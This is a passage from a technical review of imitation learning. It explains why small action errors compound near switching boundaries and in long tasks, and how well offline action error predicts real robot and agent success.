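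Zhang and colleagues point out that a small trajectory error guarantees a small loss if the reward varies smoothly. But a large error near a switching boundary may mean either a collision or a harmless pass on the other side of the obstacle.

### Dithering

One-step regret can also understate the harm, because an imitator that chooses a side again at every step may never settle on one. Suppose the vehicle is nine steps from a post directly ahead. Each step moves it 10 centimetres to the left or right, and it must be 50 centimetres off centre to get past. An expert picks a side and is far enough over after five steps. If the imitator cannot distinguish the better side until the vehicle is 50 centimetres off centre, and before then chooses left or right with equal probability at each step, the vehicle gets past the post in only 22% of runs.

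None of the first five choices has any regret, because action values are calculated as if the vehicle acts optimally afterwards, and it can then still get clear whatever those choices were. The regret arises later, for example when the vehicle is 10 centimetres to the left with four steps to go and turns back towards the centre. The performance difference lemma correctly accounts for this regret, but a test on the expert's contexts would miss it because the expert is never that close to the post and still in the middle.

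A policy that flips a fair coin at every step is the worst case. A trained policy usually favours the left more strongly as the vehicle moves left, so dithering lasts only if each step is short compared with the strip in which the policy is undecided. A deterministic policy that jumps at the centre does not dither here, because one step to the left makes left the better side, though sensor noise can still make it switch back. Pomerleau's road-following network had this problem in a real vehicle, often swinging between the two branches of a fork.

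Suppose instead that a smooth policy steers away from the centre in proportion to the vehicle's offset, reaching a full swing at 50 centimetres. Each step then increases the offset by 20%, or 5.2-fold over nine steps, and the vehicle hits the post only if it starts within 9.7 centimetres of the centre. With 18 steps of warning, that distance falls to 1.9 centimetres. Repeated intermediate actions can therefore take the vehicle clear of the post on one side if there is enough time. This helps to explain why the starts that failed in Zou and colleagues' simulations lay in such a narrow band.

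### Errors that lead to more errors

Compounding error does not require a jump. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on it that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that at each step on the expert's path the imitator has a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing a different action. After its first mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar and earn nothing more. A first mistake at step $h$ costs at most the $H - h + 1$ rewards still to come, so the expected loss is at most

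$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-h+1) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 5% of the maximum return for 100 steps and 50% for 1,000.

In terms of the number of demonstrations $n$, the corresponding rate is $H^2/n$. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* recounts that no method can improve on it in general for small, table-like problems. It also sets out a better rate that Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved in 2024 for cloning with log-loss. They assumed that the learner chooses among $N$ policies, one of which is the expert's. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same context, the loss of return is at most about

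$$\frac{H \ln N}{n}$$

As a share of the maximum return, this rate does not depend on $H$ unless $N$ does. The proof treats each demonstrated run as a single example and bounds the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at any point in a new run. Longer runs give the imitator more chances to make mistakes, but longer demonstrations also show it more of the expert's decisions. For an expert that acts randomly, the rate is $H\sqrt{\ln N / n}$.

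Neither bound requires the expert's choice to vary smoothly, so both allow a jump between left and right. But like the total variation bound, they need the imitator to reproduce the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is realistic for buttons or words but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when the expert's action is a function of one number with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a learner with $n$ noiseless examples can get within about $1/n$ of the expert's actions on average and still, in the worst case, match none of them exactly.

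Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An engineer trains an imitator, runs it, and asks the expert what it would have done in the contexts the imitator reached. The engineer adds the answers to the data, trains again and repeats. The performance difference lemma shows why this should help. If the imitator errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the contexts it visits itself, and no error adds more than $u$ to the total loss, that loss is at most $u\varepsilon H$, which grows only linearly with the task length $H$.

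Near a post, DAgger collects the contexts that the expert avoids, where the vehicle is close to the post and still in the middle. These extra examples narrow the range of contexts over which the imitator has to interpolate between left and right. But the expert's answers still jump, so a smooth imitator will still steer somewhere between left and right in some contexts. If $u$ is the loss from a collision, even a linear bound may be too large to be reassuring.

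### Exponential error without a jump

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert and the physical system are both smooth. Their systems are also stable, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. In either case, the effect of a nudge of size $d$ after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t d$, for some constant $C$ and some $\rho$ below 1.

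They call an imitator *simple* if its average action has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$ and a curvature of at most $M$, and if any randomness it adds is the same in every context. A simple imitator also acts on the current context alone. An ordinary regression network with a smooth output qualifies. They constructed a family of problems in which a learner can bring the average action error on the expert's contexts down to about $\epsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations. But for every method that returns a simple imitator, at least one problem in the family has a loss of return of at least

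$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $C_2$ does not depend on $H$ or $n$. The factor $1.05^H$ is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The bound covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, because it restricts only the policy that comes out, not the method that produced it.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each context consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and each action of two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$. With one choice of their constants, the two systems are

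$$\begin{aligned}\text{System 1:}\quad & p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u_1, & q' &= -0.6p + 0.2q + u_2\\ \text{System 2:}\quad & p' = -0.9p + 0.6q + u_1, & q' &= 0.2q + u_2\end{aligned}$$

where the prime marks the value at the next step. If both actions are zero, every disturbance eventually dies out in either system. In system 1, $p$ would grow by 40% per step on its own, but $q$ pushes it back.

Each system has its own expert, which brings $p$ to zero in one step. Once $p$ is zero, both experts choose $u_1 = -0.6q$ and $u_2 = 0$. The demonstrations start with $p = 0$, so they are the same in both systems and contain no information about how to correct $p$.

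Near zero, a smooth imitator is almost linear. To copy the demonstrations, it must use

$$u_1 = a\,p - 0.6\,q$$

for some number $a$ that the data do not determine. The term $-0.6q$ cancels the effect of $q$ on $p$, including the push that kept system 1 stable. At each step, $p$ is now multiplied by $1.4 + a$ in system 1 and by $a - 0.9$ in system 2. These two factors are always 2.3 apart, so at least one of them must be 1.15 or more in size. Whatever the learner chooses, an error in $p$ grows by at least 15% per step in one of the two systems.

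The initial error comes from a second group of demonstrations, which start in a different region. The expert's action there follows an unknown curved function that the imitator can only approximate, and the approximation error pushes $p$ slightly away from zero. The imitator could avoid the growth by not copying $-0.6q$, but it would then depart from the expert on the first group of demonstrations, and its error would be at least the second term in the bound.

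Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a version of this problem. During training, the error on held-out expert actions fell while the error in actual runs rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy in that comparison, because the system is stable when left alone. Policies that executed several actions between observations did not show exponential growth in error.

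A clone can therefore fail without a jump, and a failure late in a long task is not by itself evidence of a jump. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and doesn't show how often real tasks resemble these two systems.

### Ways out of the lower bound

A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid the bound by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss is then at most a constant times the action error, whatever the number of steps. Varied demonstrations also help. If the expert's contexts spread smoothly over a region in every direction, the data show how the expert corrects small deviations, and the error from ordinary cloning of a smooth expert grows only polynomially.

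Other ways to avoid the problem change the type of policy. Suppose the context is a single number $x$, and the next context is either $\rho x + u$ or $-\rho x + u$, where the learner knows $\rho > 1$ but not the sign. A smooth policy is close to $u = kx$ near zero, and no value of $k$ works for both signs. But a policy that alternates between $u = \rho x$ and $u = -\rho x$ soon applies the right one and brings $x$ to exactly zero. Choosing between the two by coin toss also works, although in a few unlucky runs $x$ will grow large before it reaches zero.

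The third solution is a deterministic policy that jumps infinitely often near zero. The learner divides the distances from zero into bands, each $(2\rho)^2$ times as wide as the one inside it, and uses $\rho x$ in every other band and $-\rho x$ in the rest. A wrong choice multiplies $x$ by $2\rho$, so two wrong choices in a row take it into the next band, where the policy makes the opposite choice and brings it to zero. The error therefore never grows by more than a fixed factor, which shows that a discontinuous policy can succeed at imitating a smooth expert when a smooth policy fails.

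None of these changes to the policy is enough if the system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for such systems with enough context dimensions, worst-case errors double at every step until they reach a fixed size. This applies to every method that learns only from the expert's runs, including those that use memory or randomness.

### When a jump does little harm

Chen and Dang's convergence theorem also covers problems with many steps, provided the pension pot has zero probability of landing exactly on a switching boundary. In their example, the retiree makes 31 withdrawals over 30 years. An early error changes the size of the pot, so the network makes later decisions in contexts that differ from those under the optimal policy.

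Their proof works one date at a time. Suppose the pot under the network's policy is close to the optimal pot at some date, with high probability. They surround the switching boundaries with a set so small that the optimal pot is rarely in it. Outside this set, the optimal withdrawal varies continuously and a large enough network can match it closely, so the network's withdrawal is also close to the optimal one. The next pot, after the withdrawal and the market's return, varies continuously with the current pot and the withdrawal, so the two pots are still close at the next date, with high probability.

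This is consistent with the exponential lower bound because Chen and Dang fix the number of decisions, $H$, and let the network and the data grow. With $H$ fixed, even $1.05^H\epsilon_n$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. They prove no convergence rate, so their theorem does not establish how large the network must be for a longer task. They also trained their networks on the objective itself, not by behavioural cloning.

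A network of limited size has a strip of finite width around the boundary, so contexts can fall in the strip even if the probability of landing exactly on the boundary is zero. If the contexts have a probability density of at most $m$ near the boundary and the strip has half-width $w$, the expected number of steps spent in it during a task of $H$ steps is at most $2mwH$. To keep this bound constant in a task ten times as long, the strip must be one-tenth as wide.

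The theory in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* is less tolerant of jumps. Quantisation divides a continuous range of actions into a finite set, so that a model can choose among them as a language model chooses among words. If rounding changes an action by at most $\varepsilon_q$, and the system is stable, the paper bounds the loss for a random expert by about

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q$$

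This bound requires the quantised policy to be smooth, meaning that it assigns similar probabilities to each action in nearby contexts. A related bound for deterministic experts requires actions in nearby contexts to be within a small threshold of each other, which rules out an expert that jumps. This condition applies to every pair of contexts, whereas Chen and Dang can ignore contexts near the boundary because the optimal pot is rarely there.

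That does not show that quantised policies fail at jumps, and in the worked example two bins reproduce the expert's actions with no rounding error. But the paper does show that smoothness cannot be left out. It constructs a smooth expert and a learned quantiser for which the quantised policy loses a fixed share of the return, even though the rounding error is tiny on average over the expert's contexts. Evenly sized bins are safer because they limit the error everywhere, not just on average.

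One variant does not require smoothness. The learner starts from the first context, simulates the whole run in a learned model of the system, and then executes the resulting actions without observing the system again. This reduces the rounding term from $H^2\varepsilon_q$ to $H\varepsilon_q$. With 256 bins between −1 and 1 and $H = 100$, the term falls from 39 to 0.39, ignoring constants. The system must still be stable, the model must be accurate, and the policy cannot react to anything unexpected.

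### Acting in chunks

*Action chunking* is a less extreme version of the same idea. The policy predicts several actions and executes them all before using a new observation to predict again. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents exponential error growth if the system is stable when left alone. The imitator cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system's stability has time to shrink them. If the chunk is long enough, they shrink by more than the next prediction can enlarge them. The trajectory error is then at most a constant times the squared action error on the expert's runs, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's steepness.

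In experiments on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, success rose sharply when the policy executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting many actions but executing only the first did not have the same effect. The expert was deterministic and saw the full state, so neither multimodality nor hidden context can explain the gain. Chunking severely reduced performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks the arm's stability.

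At a jump, chunking can help one imitator and harm another. For the vehicle nine steps from the post, the next table compares the policy that tosses a coin for each chunk with the smooth policy that steers in proportion to the vehicle's offset.

| Actions per chunk | Coin-tosser: runs that get clear from the centre | Smooth policy: distance from the centre within which starts hit the post |
|---|---|---|
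| 1 | 22% | 9.7 cm |
| 3 | 50% | 12.2 cm |
| 5 | 100% | 13.9 cm |
| 9 | 100% | 17.9 cm |

With a longer chunk of actions, a policy that picks left or right at random has to keep to one side for the whole chunk. A smooth policy instead keeps to the average of the two sides, and has fewer chances to strengthen a small initial turn. The choice of model therefore matters, because generative policies such as diffusion policies can sample a whole swerve to one side, while a regression policy outputs a single compromise between left and right.

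### Adding noise to the demonstrations

*Noise injection* changes the data instead of the policy, so it suits systems that are unstable when left alone. While the expert acts, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each action before it takes effect. The recording keeps the expert's intended action, so the data show how the expert recovers from small errors without teaching the imitator to make them. Zhang and colleagues combine these runs with undisturbed ones, because an imitator trained only on disturbed runs may learn too little about the expert's normal path.

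With equal shares of each, they proved that the trajectory error is at most about

$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2} \times \text{the squared action error on the mixed data}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the expert and the system are. The growth is linear in $H$ instead of exponential. The noise need not reach every possible context. It disturbs the system most in the directions in which the imitator's own errors would grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples.

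On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, even though it collected all its data before training rather than running the imitator to get more. Larger disturbances worked better, up to a point. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined performance.

Near a switching boundary, the disturbances should also produce more examples of the contexts that an expert normally leaves quickly, and so narrow the gap between left and right. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the expert is smooth and that any two of its runs that start close together stay close together. Near the boundary, runs that start a millimetre apart can pass on opposite sides of a post. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some experts, such as controllers that replan at every step, are not smooth. They expect the result to extend to piecewise smooth experts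 but have not proved it.

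## How well do offline action scores predict success in practice?

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared offline scores with the results of 930 runs on a real robot arm. The arm, an inexpensive SO-101, had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and tested 82 checkpoints (saved versions of a network) on the same ten arrangements of the balls. ACT outputs a single sequence of actions and trains with absolute error, while Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 are generative. SmolVLA and π0.5 were pretrained on other robot data, and the other two started from scratch.

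Cowling kept 25 demonstrations out of training. For each recorded frame, the policy receives the camera images and joint positions and outputs its next actions, but the robot does not execute them. The *action error* is the average distance between these actions and the demonstrator's:

$$\text{action error} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big|\hat a_{n,h,j}-a_{n,h,j}\big|$$

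Here $N$ is the number of frames, $J$ is the number of joints (six, counting the gripper), and $H$ is the number of actions the robot would execute before predicting again.

### Comparing policies of the same kind

Cowling measured how well error predicted success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success and +1 if lower error always goes with lower success. The correlation was negative within each kind of policy, as it should be if error predicts success. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise the success rate, so the correlation could be negative even if the error added no information beyond the number of demonstrations. To check this, Cowling simulated the experiment 5,000 times with success depending only on the number of demonstrations.

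| Policy | Error against success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, original demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demonstrations | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |

Ranking the policies by their number of demonstrations would have worked about as well as ranking them by offline score. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, most checkpoints had only ten runs, and when a checkpoint had a second set of ten, its number of successes differed by two on average. This noise could hide a weak relationship.

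The generative policies' validation loss was a worse guide than their action error. These policies learn to remove noise added to demonstrated actions, and the loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while action error stayed flat when there were few training demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were many. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these runs at its first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop, but ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the study doesn't show whether success also improved during training.

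### Comparing different kinds of policy

At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90, meaning that rows with higher error generally had higher success. Ranking the rows by error gives the same order as ranking them by success, except that two neighbours are swapped. With only five rows, a random order would match at least this closely about one time in 24. Diffusion Policy with the original demonstrations had the lowest error, but succeeded in only 2 of 20 runs at 200 demonstrations and in 3 of 110 across all dataset sizes. ACT had the highest error and succeeded in 35 of 40 runs.

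Part of this inversion comes from the way Cowling measured the error. ACT's error covers 100 future actions, or 3.3 seconds, while Diffusion Policy's covers 24, or 0.8 seconds, and actions further ahead are harder to predict. The longer horizon is a likelier explanation for ACT's high error than another possibility Cowling raises, that ACT outputs an average motion while a generative policy can choose a good motion the demonstrator didn't use. Outputting an average should make ACT's error lower than the others', since an average or median minimises the expected error.

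Only SmolVLA and π0.5 had the same horizon, 50 actions. Their errors at 200 demonstrations were 4.98 and 5.11, measured in degrees for every joint except the gripper, and their success rates were 38% and 73%. Cowling regards this as a case where the inversion still holds, since the policy with the lower error succeeded less often. The errors are closer to a tie, but they still did not reflect the large difference in success.

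### Arms that never start

Most of that difference came from runs in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its rest position. This was the most common failure in the study, occurring in 47% of SmolVLA's runs and 96% of the runs of Diffusion Policy with the original demonstrations, but in none of the runs of ACT or π0.5. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of runs and π0.5 in 73%.

Held-out demonstrations don't include cases where the robot never starts moving, because the operator always moved eventually. The closest frames are at the start of each recording, before the operator has begun, when the demonstrated action is to hold still. A policy that would hold still forever gets a low error on those frames. SmolVLA's action error was only weakly correlated with how often it started moving (−0.18), but strongly correlated with success in the runs where it did (−0.81).

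*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), an earlier study of the same robot, tested whether these opening frames, which lasted a median of 2.8 seconds, caused the failure. After Cowling removed them and retrained Diffusion Policy with the same recipe, it failed to start in 15 of 150 runs, compared with 106 of 110 before. In the later study, with the amount of data and random seed matched, trimming raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The policies trained on trimmed demonstrations had slightly higher action errors, though on a different set of frames. To rule out a change in the equipment between the two test periods, Cowling also trained a new policy on the untrimmed demonstrations and tested it alongside the others. The new policy failed to start in 9 of 10 runs.

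The failure looks more like hidden context than a switching boundary. The operator eventually moved for a reason that the cameras could not see, such as being ready. The best action did not jump, because moving is always better than waiting when the arm is at rest and the ball is on the table. Waiting for one frame also loses only a thirtieth of a second, and the task fails only because the policy keeps waiting. One could still interpret the failure as a jump in the demonstrator's action, which changes from rest to motion while the camera view stays almost the same. A policy that gives similar actions for similar views would struggle to copy that change, but Cowling does not test this interpretation.

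Hidden context does not fully explain the failure either, because a policy that sampled faithfully from the demonstrations would start moving. The operator waited for about 84 frames, and Diffusion Policy executes 24 actions at a time, so about 29% of the action sequences that begin during the wait include the first movement. The policy samples about 37 sequences in 30 seconds. If these were independent, the chance that none of them included the first movement would be about four in a million.

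The trained policies were therefore much more likely to hold still than the demonstrations warranted. The later study cites evidence that diffusion policies trained on small datasets behave much like lookup tables of their training actions. If so, a policy might retrieve the same motionless sequence every time its view is unchanged, but nobody has checked this on these policies.

Cowling offers another partial explanation. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so for many opening frames they were trained to predict a sequence with no movement. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, and most of its sequences include the first movement. But π0.5 also predicts only about 1.6 seconds ahead, and it always started. Lighting also had some effect. The test room was about half as bright as the room in the recordings, and with brighter light 16 of 50 Diffusion Policy runs started,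 up from 2. Trimming would help under any of these explanations, so its success doesn't show which is right.

These results come from one task on one arm. Cowling, the only author of both studies, works at the company fysical.ai. One operator recorded the demonstrations and scored the runs, knowing which policy was in control, although a later check against the recordings changed only 2% of the scores. The trimming experiment is the strongest evidence in the two studies because it changed the data and kept the training recipe fixed. It shows that idle frames can stop a policy from starting, but not that other failures have a similar cause.

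### Earlier evidence from driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. Each network received a camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". They scored the networks on recorded driving, then had them drive routes in a town and weather not included in the training data.

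Among the half with the lowest squared error, the correlation between this error and the share of completed routes was only 0.39, ignoring its sign. They tried changing the recorded data and changing the score:

| Offline test | Correlation with completed routes |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with disturbances to the recorded driver's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, with two extra cameras facing left and right | 0.77 |
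| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Correct choice of left, straight or right, front camera | 0.65 |

Sorting the steering angles into left, straight and right makes the score ignore small errors and count only wrong directions. If failures came from choosing the wrong direction or failing to choose, this should help the score predict driving success. But adding images from the extra cameras helped more, without changing how the score was calculated. These images resemble what a car sees after drifting off course, so this result points to compounding error.

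Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials. The correct steering could well jump within a few metres at a turn. But they trained the network that crashed with squared error and one camera, and the other with absolute error and three cameras. The crashes could therefore have come from averaging at the turn or from never having learned to recover from small deviations.

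Seven years later, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether offline tests adequately reflect how well a model drives on the road.

### Earlier evidence from robot arms

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed that validation loss can be a very poor way to choose a checkpoint. Their paper, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, is usually called robomimic, after its software. They trained policies to control simulated robot arms and measured success over 50 runs for each checkpoint they evaluated. In one test, they held back 30% of the demonstrations to calculate the validation loss.

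| Task | Success of the best checkpoint | Success of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a square nut onto a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 64.0% | 0.7% |

In their main comparison, which used 10% of the data for validation, the final checkpoint and the one with the lowest validation loss had success rates 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's. Cowling cites this result as a 50 to 100% reduction "on the robot", but the comparison was in simulation and the smallest reduction was 10%.

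Validation loss was usually lowest early in training, and success kept rising long afterwards. This may be because these policies output a mixture of bell curves over actions. Log-loss, the usual loss for such policies, rises steeply when a policy becomes too confident in slightly inaccurate actions, even if its actions are improving. Cowling's generative policies showed a similar pattern with a different loss.

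Another experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues suggests that averaging at jumps was not the main problem in these two tasks. They replaced the mixture with a single output action, turning the network into a regression policy. With demonstrations from one skilled operator, success fell only from 84.0% to 82.0% with the nut, and from 71.3% to 69.3% with the hammer. If averaging had been a common cause of failure, the regression policy should have done much worse. Yet choosing a policy by validation loss failed almost completely on the same demonstrations. With demonstrations from six operators of varying skill, the single output did much more harm, and success with the hammer fell from 65.3% to 27.3%. Different operators may choose different actions in the same context, so the larger drop could be due to multimodality rather than a jump.

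Later results are mixed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports an evaluation of six checkpoints on a real robot in three kinds of task. The checkpoints' squared action error predicted real success poorly, with an average correlation of 0.308 (with the sign reversed so that 1 would be perfect). Success in SIMPLER, a simulator made to look like the real scenes, correlated with success on the robot at 0.924.

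*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, found that in simulation the action error was between 22 and 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. This comparison may understate how well action error predicts success, because the errors are from checkpoints before a final stage of training and the success rates are from after it.

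*WorldToken* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.98 between action error and success across a wide set of policies in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, but the error did not reliably rank checkpoints that were close together. Such a score can separate very good policies from very bad ones but may be of little use for choosing between two good ones, which is the choice an engineer usually faces.

### Scoring only the critical moments

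A robot carrying a bottle can lift it a little higher than the demonstrator did without affecting the task, but it must line up its gripper precisely to grasp the bottle. Carrying takes up more of the recording, so it dominates the average error. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) therefore measures the error only in segments where accuracy matters, such as grasps, insertions and precise alignment. A vision-language model marks these segments in each held-out recording. The score also allows for slight differences in timing and averages overlapping predictions as the robot would when running.

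Huang and colleagues tested the score on 27 checkpoints in a simulation with 49 tasks. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The checkpoint with the lowest ordinary squared error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the most successful checkpoint, which had the best new score. Restricting the error to critical segments was the most important change, and by itself improved the correlation to −0.78.

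The two scores differed most when Huang and colleagues compared five policies trained on between 20% and 100% of the data. Ordinary squared error ranked them almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of +0.90 with success, while the new score's correlation was −0.70. When the researchers varied the length of training, both scores ranked the policies perfectly. Cowling also varied the amount of data but found the opposite for ordinary error, which fell steadily as the number of demonstrations grew. The experiments used different tasks, policies and error measures, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree.

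When the simulated background and table looked different from those in training, the two scores had similar rank correlations with success (−0.66 for the new score and −0.68 for ordinary error). But the policy with the best new score succeeded only 1.4 percentage points less often than the best policy, compared with 12.5 points for the policy with the lowest ordinary error. On a real robot, the new score predicted success well when the same people had recorded the training and validation data. For one task, pulling out a plug, different people had recorded the two sets, and in new environments both scores ranked four policies in partly the wrong order (a rank correlation of +0.40). Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the operators' style. A competent policy can still act differently from the person in the validation recordings.

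These results fit the worked example, where equal errors can have very different regrets. They show that accuracy matters more at some moments than at others, but this can happen without a jump in the optimal action. In a grasp, the best action may vary smoothly with the bottle's position, and a small error may still make the gripper miss. The method could also miss a jump that matters. If a robot has to carry the bottle past a post, it chooses a side while carrying, and the vision-language model may not mark that phase as critical. The model would probably also leave out the opening frames, so the method would not detect an arm that never starts.

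A more direct solution is to estimate action values. *Physical AI* describes off-policy classification, a method for robotic grasping that predicts success from learned values of $Q$ instead of distances between actions. Across 15 models with real success rates between 17% and 91%, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success. The method does not treat every deviation from the expert as a mistake, but demonstrations alone do not contain enough information to learn the values of $Q$.

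### Software agents

Researchers often score agents that operate websites, phones or computers by their *step accuracy*, the share of recorded steps at which the agent chooses the demonstrator's action. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a constructed example of how this measure can mislead. A single screen has three possible actions: the demonstrated one, another that works equally well, and one that fails.

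| | Demonstrated action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Step accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before more training | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 20% | 90% |
| After more training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% |

In this example, step accuracy doubles while success falls from 90% to 50%. This happens because step accuracy counts the other valid action as wrong. A jump between similar screens cannot be the cause, since the example contains only one screen.

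The same step accuracy can lead to very different success rates on longer tasks. Suppose an agent matches the demonstrator on 95% of steps, and its mismatches are independent. If every mismatch ruins the task, the agent completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If half of the mismatches are valid alternatives, it completes 60%, and if all of them are, it completes every task.

*GUI-Libra* argues that step accuracy can therefore predict success poorly, and that compounding error makes this worse. Its example is a calculation rather than a measurement, so it does not show how large the gap is for real agents. It also does not address whether their errors cluster where a small difference on the screen changes the right action. One could test this with pairs of nearly identical screens, such as a form just before and after its "Submit" button becomes active. If jumps are a major cause of failure, agents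 should make more mistakes on these pairs than on equally difficult pairs where the right action stays the same.

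## Do policy models that can represent jumps solve the problem?

A smooth network can produce a jump if it only scores the possible actions and a separate step picks the one with the best score. The classifier that chooses between −1 and +1 already works this way. *Implicit behavioural cloning*, which Florence and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the idea to continuous actions. Their network takes the context and a candidate action together and outputs one number, the energy $E(x,a)$. The policy outputs the action with the lowest energy:

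$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_a E(x,a)$$

The network learns by contrast. For each demonstrated action $a_i$, the computer draws $M$ wrong actions $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_M$, in the simplest version at random from the allowed range, and training minimises

$$-\ln \frac{e^{-E(x_i,a_i)}}{e^{-E(x_i,a_i)} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-E(x_i,\tilde a_j)}}$$

This is the log-loss for picking the demonstrated action from a set of candidates. With three wrong actions and all four energies equal, the loss is 1.39. If the demonstrated action's energy is 2 lower than each of the others, the loss falls to 0.34.

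The simplest version of the policy chooses an action by drawing thousands of candidates at random, resampling them so that low-energy candidates are more common, and shifting them slightly at random. After three rounds, it takes the one with the lowest energy.

### Why a continuous energy can give a jump

Florence and colleagues proved two theorems about what such a policy can represent. The first is that, for any rule that assigns one or more actions to each context and has a closed graph, there is a continuous energy whose lowest points are exactly the assigned actions. This theorem applies to the worked example because its set of optimal actions has a closed graph.

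The proof defines the energy of a point $(x,a)$ as its distance from the graph of the rule, plotted with contexts on one axis and actions on the other. This distance is zero on the graph and, because the graph is closed, positive everywhere else. It also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since moving a point by some amount cannot change its distance from the graph by more than that amount.

In the worked example, where the graph is two horizontal segments, this gives the following energies:

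| Context $x$ | Energy of −1 | Energy of 0 | Energy of +1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Each energy changes by at most 0.1 from one row to the next, but the best action jumps by 2. A regression network would need an infinite slope to reproduce that jump.

The second theorem allows for an imperfect network. Suppose the network's energy differs everywhere by less than $\varepsilon$ from the true energy, which is twice the distance to the graph. The true energy is zero on the graph, so the learned energy there is below $\varepsilon$. The action the policy picks has a learned energy at least as low, so its true energy is below $2\varepsilon$ and it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the graph.

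With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the worked example, the policy may switch up to 0.05 too early or too late, and its action may be off by up to 0.05. It can never output 0, because every point $(x,0)$ is at least 1 away from the graph. Its regret is below 0.15 in every context, while a ramp of any steepness has regret 1 at its centre. However, the guarantee does not ensure that the policy keeps every optimal action, because a small error in the energy can make it lose some when several are optimal.

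The negated reward, $-a^2 - xa$, is another continuous energy with the same lowest points, and so is $-ka^2 - xa$ for any positive $k$. The network only has to learn where the lowest point is, and the demonstrations don't determine $k$. An energy fitted to them therefore need not equal the negated reward, so an engineer can't use it to tell how much reward a second-best action would lose.

Florence and colleagues note that the theorems prove that a suitable energy exists, not that training will find it. Even with a good energy, the search for its lowest point may fail because it usually has many local minima.

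### Particles and blocks

The particle task, in which the expert abruptly switches goals, isolates a jump better than any of their other experiments. Energy-based policies maintained a 95% success rate in up to 16 dimensions, compared with 8 for regression policies. A policy that copied the action from the most similar recorded context did well only in one dimension, so the task requires generalisation. Searching for the energy-based policy's action by drawing random candidates stopped working beyond five dimensions. Reaching 16 required either a separate network for each dimension or *Langevin sampling*, which moves candidates towards lower energy while adding noise.

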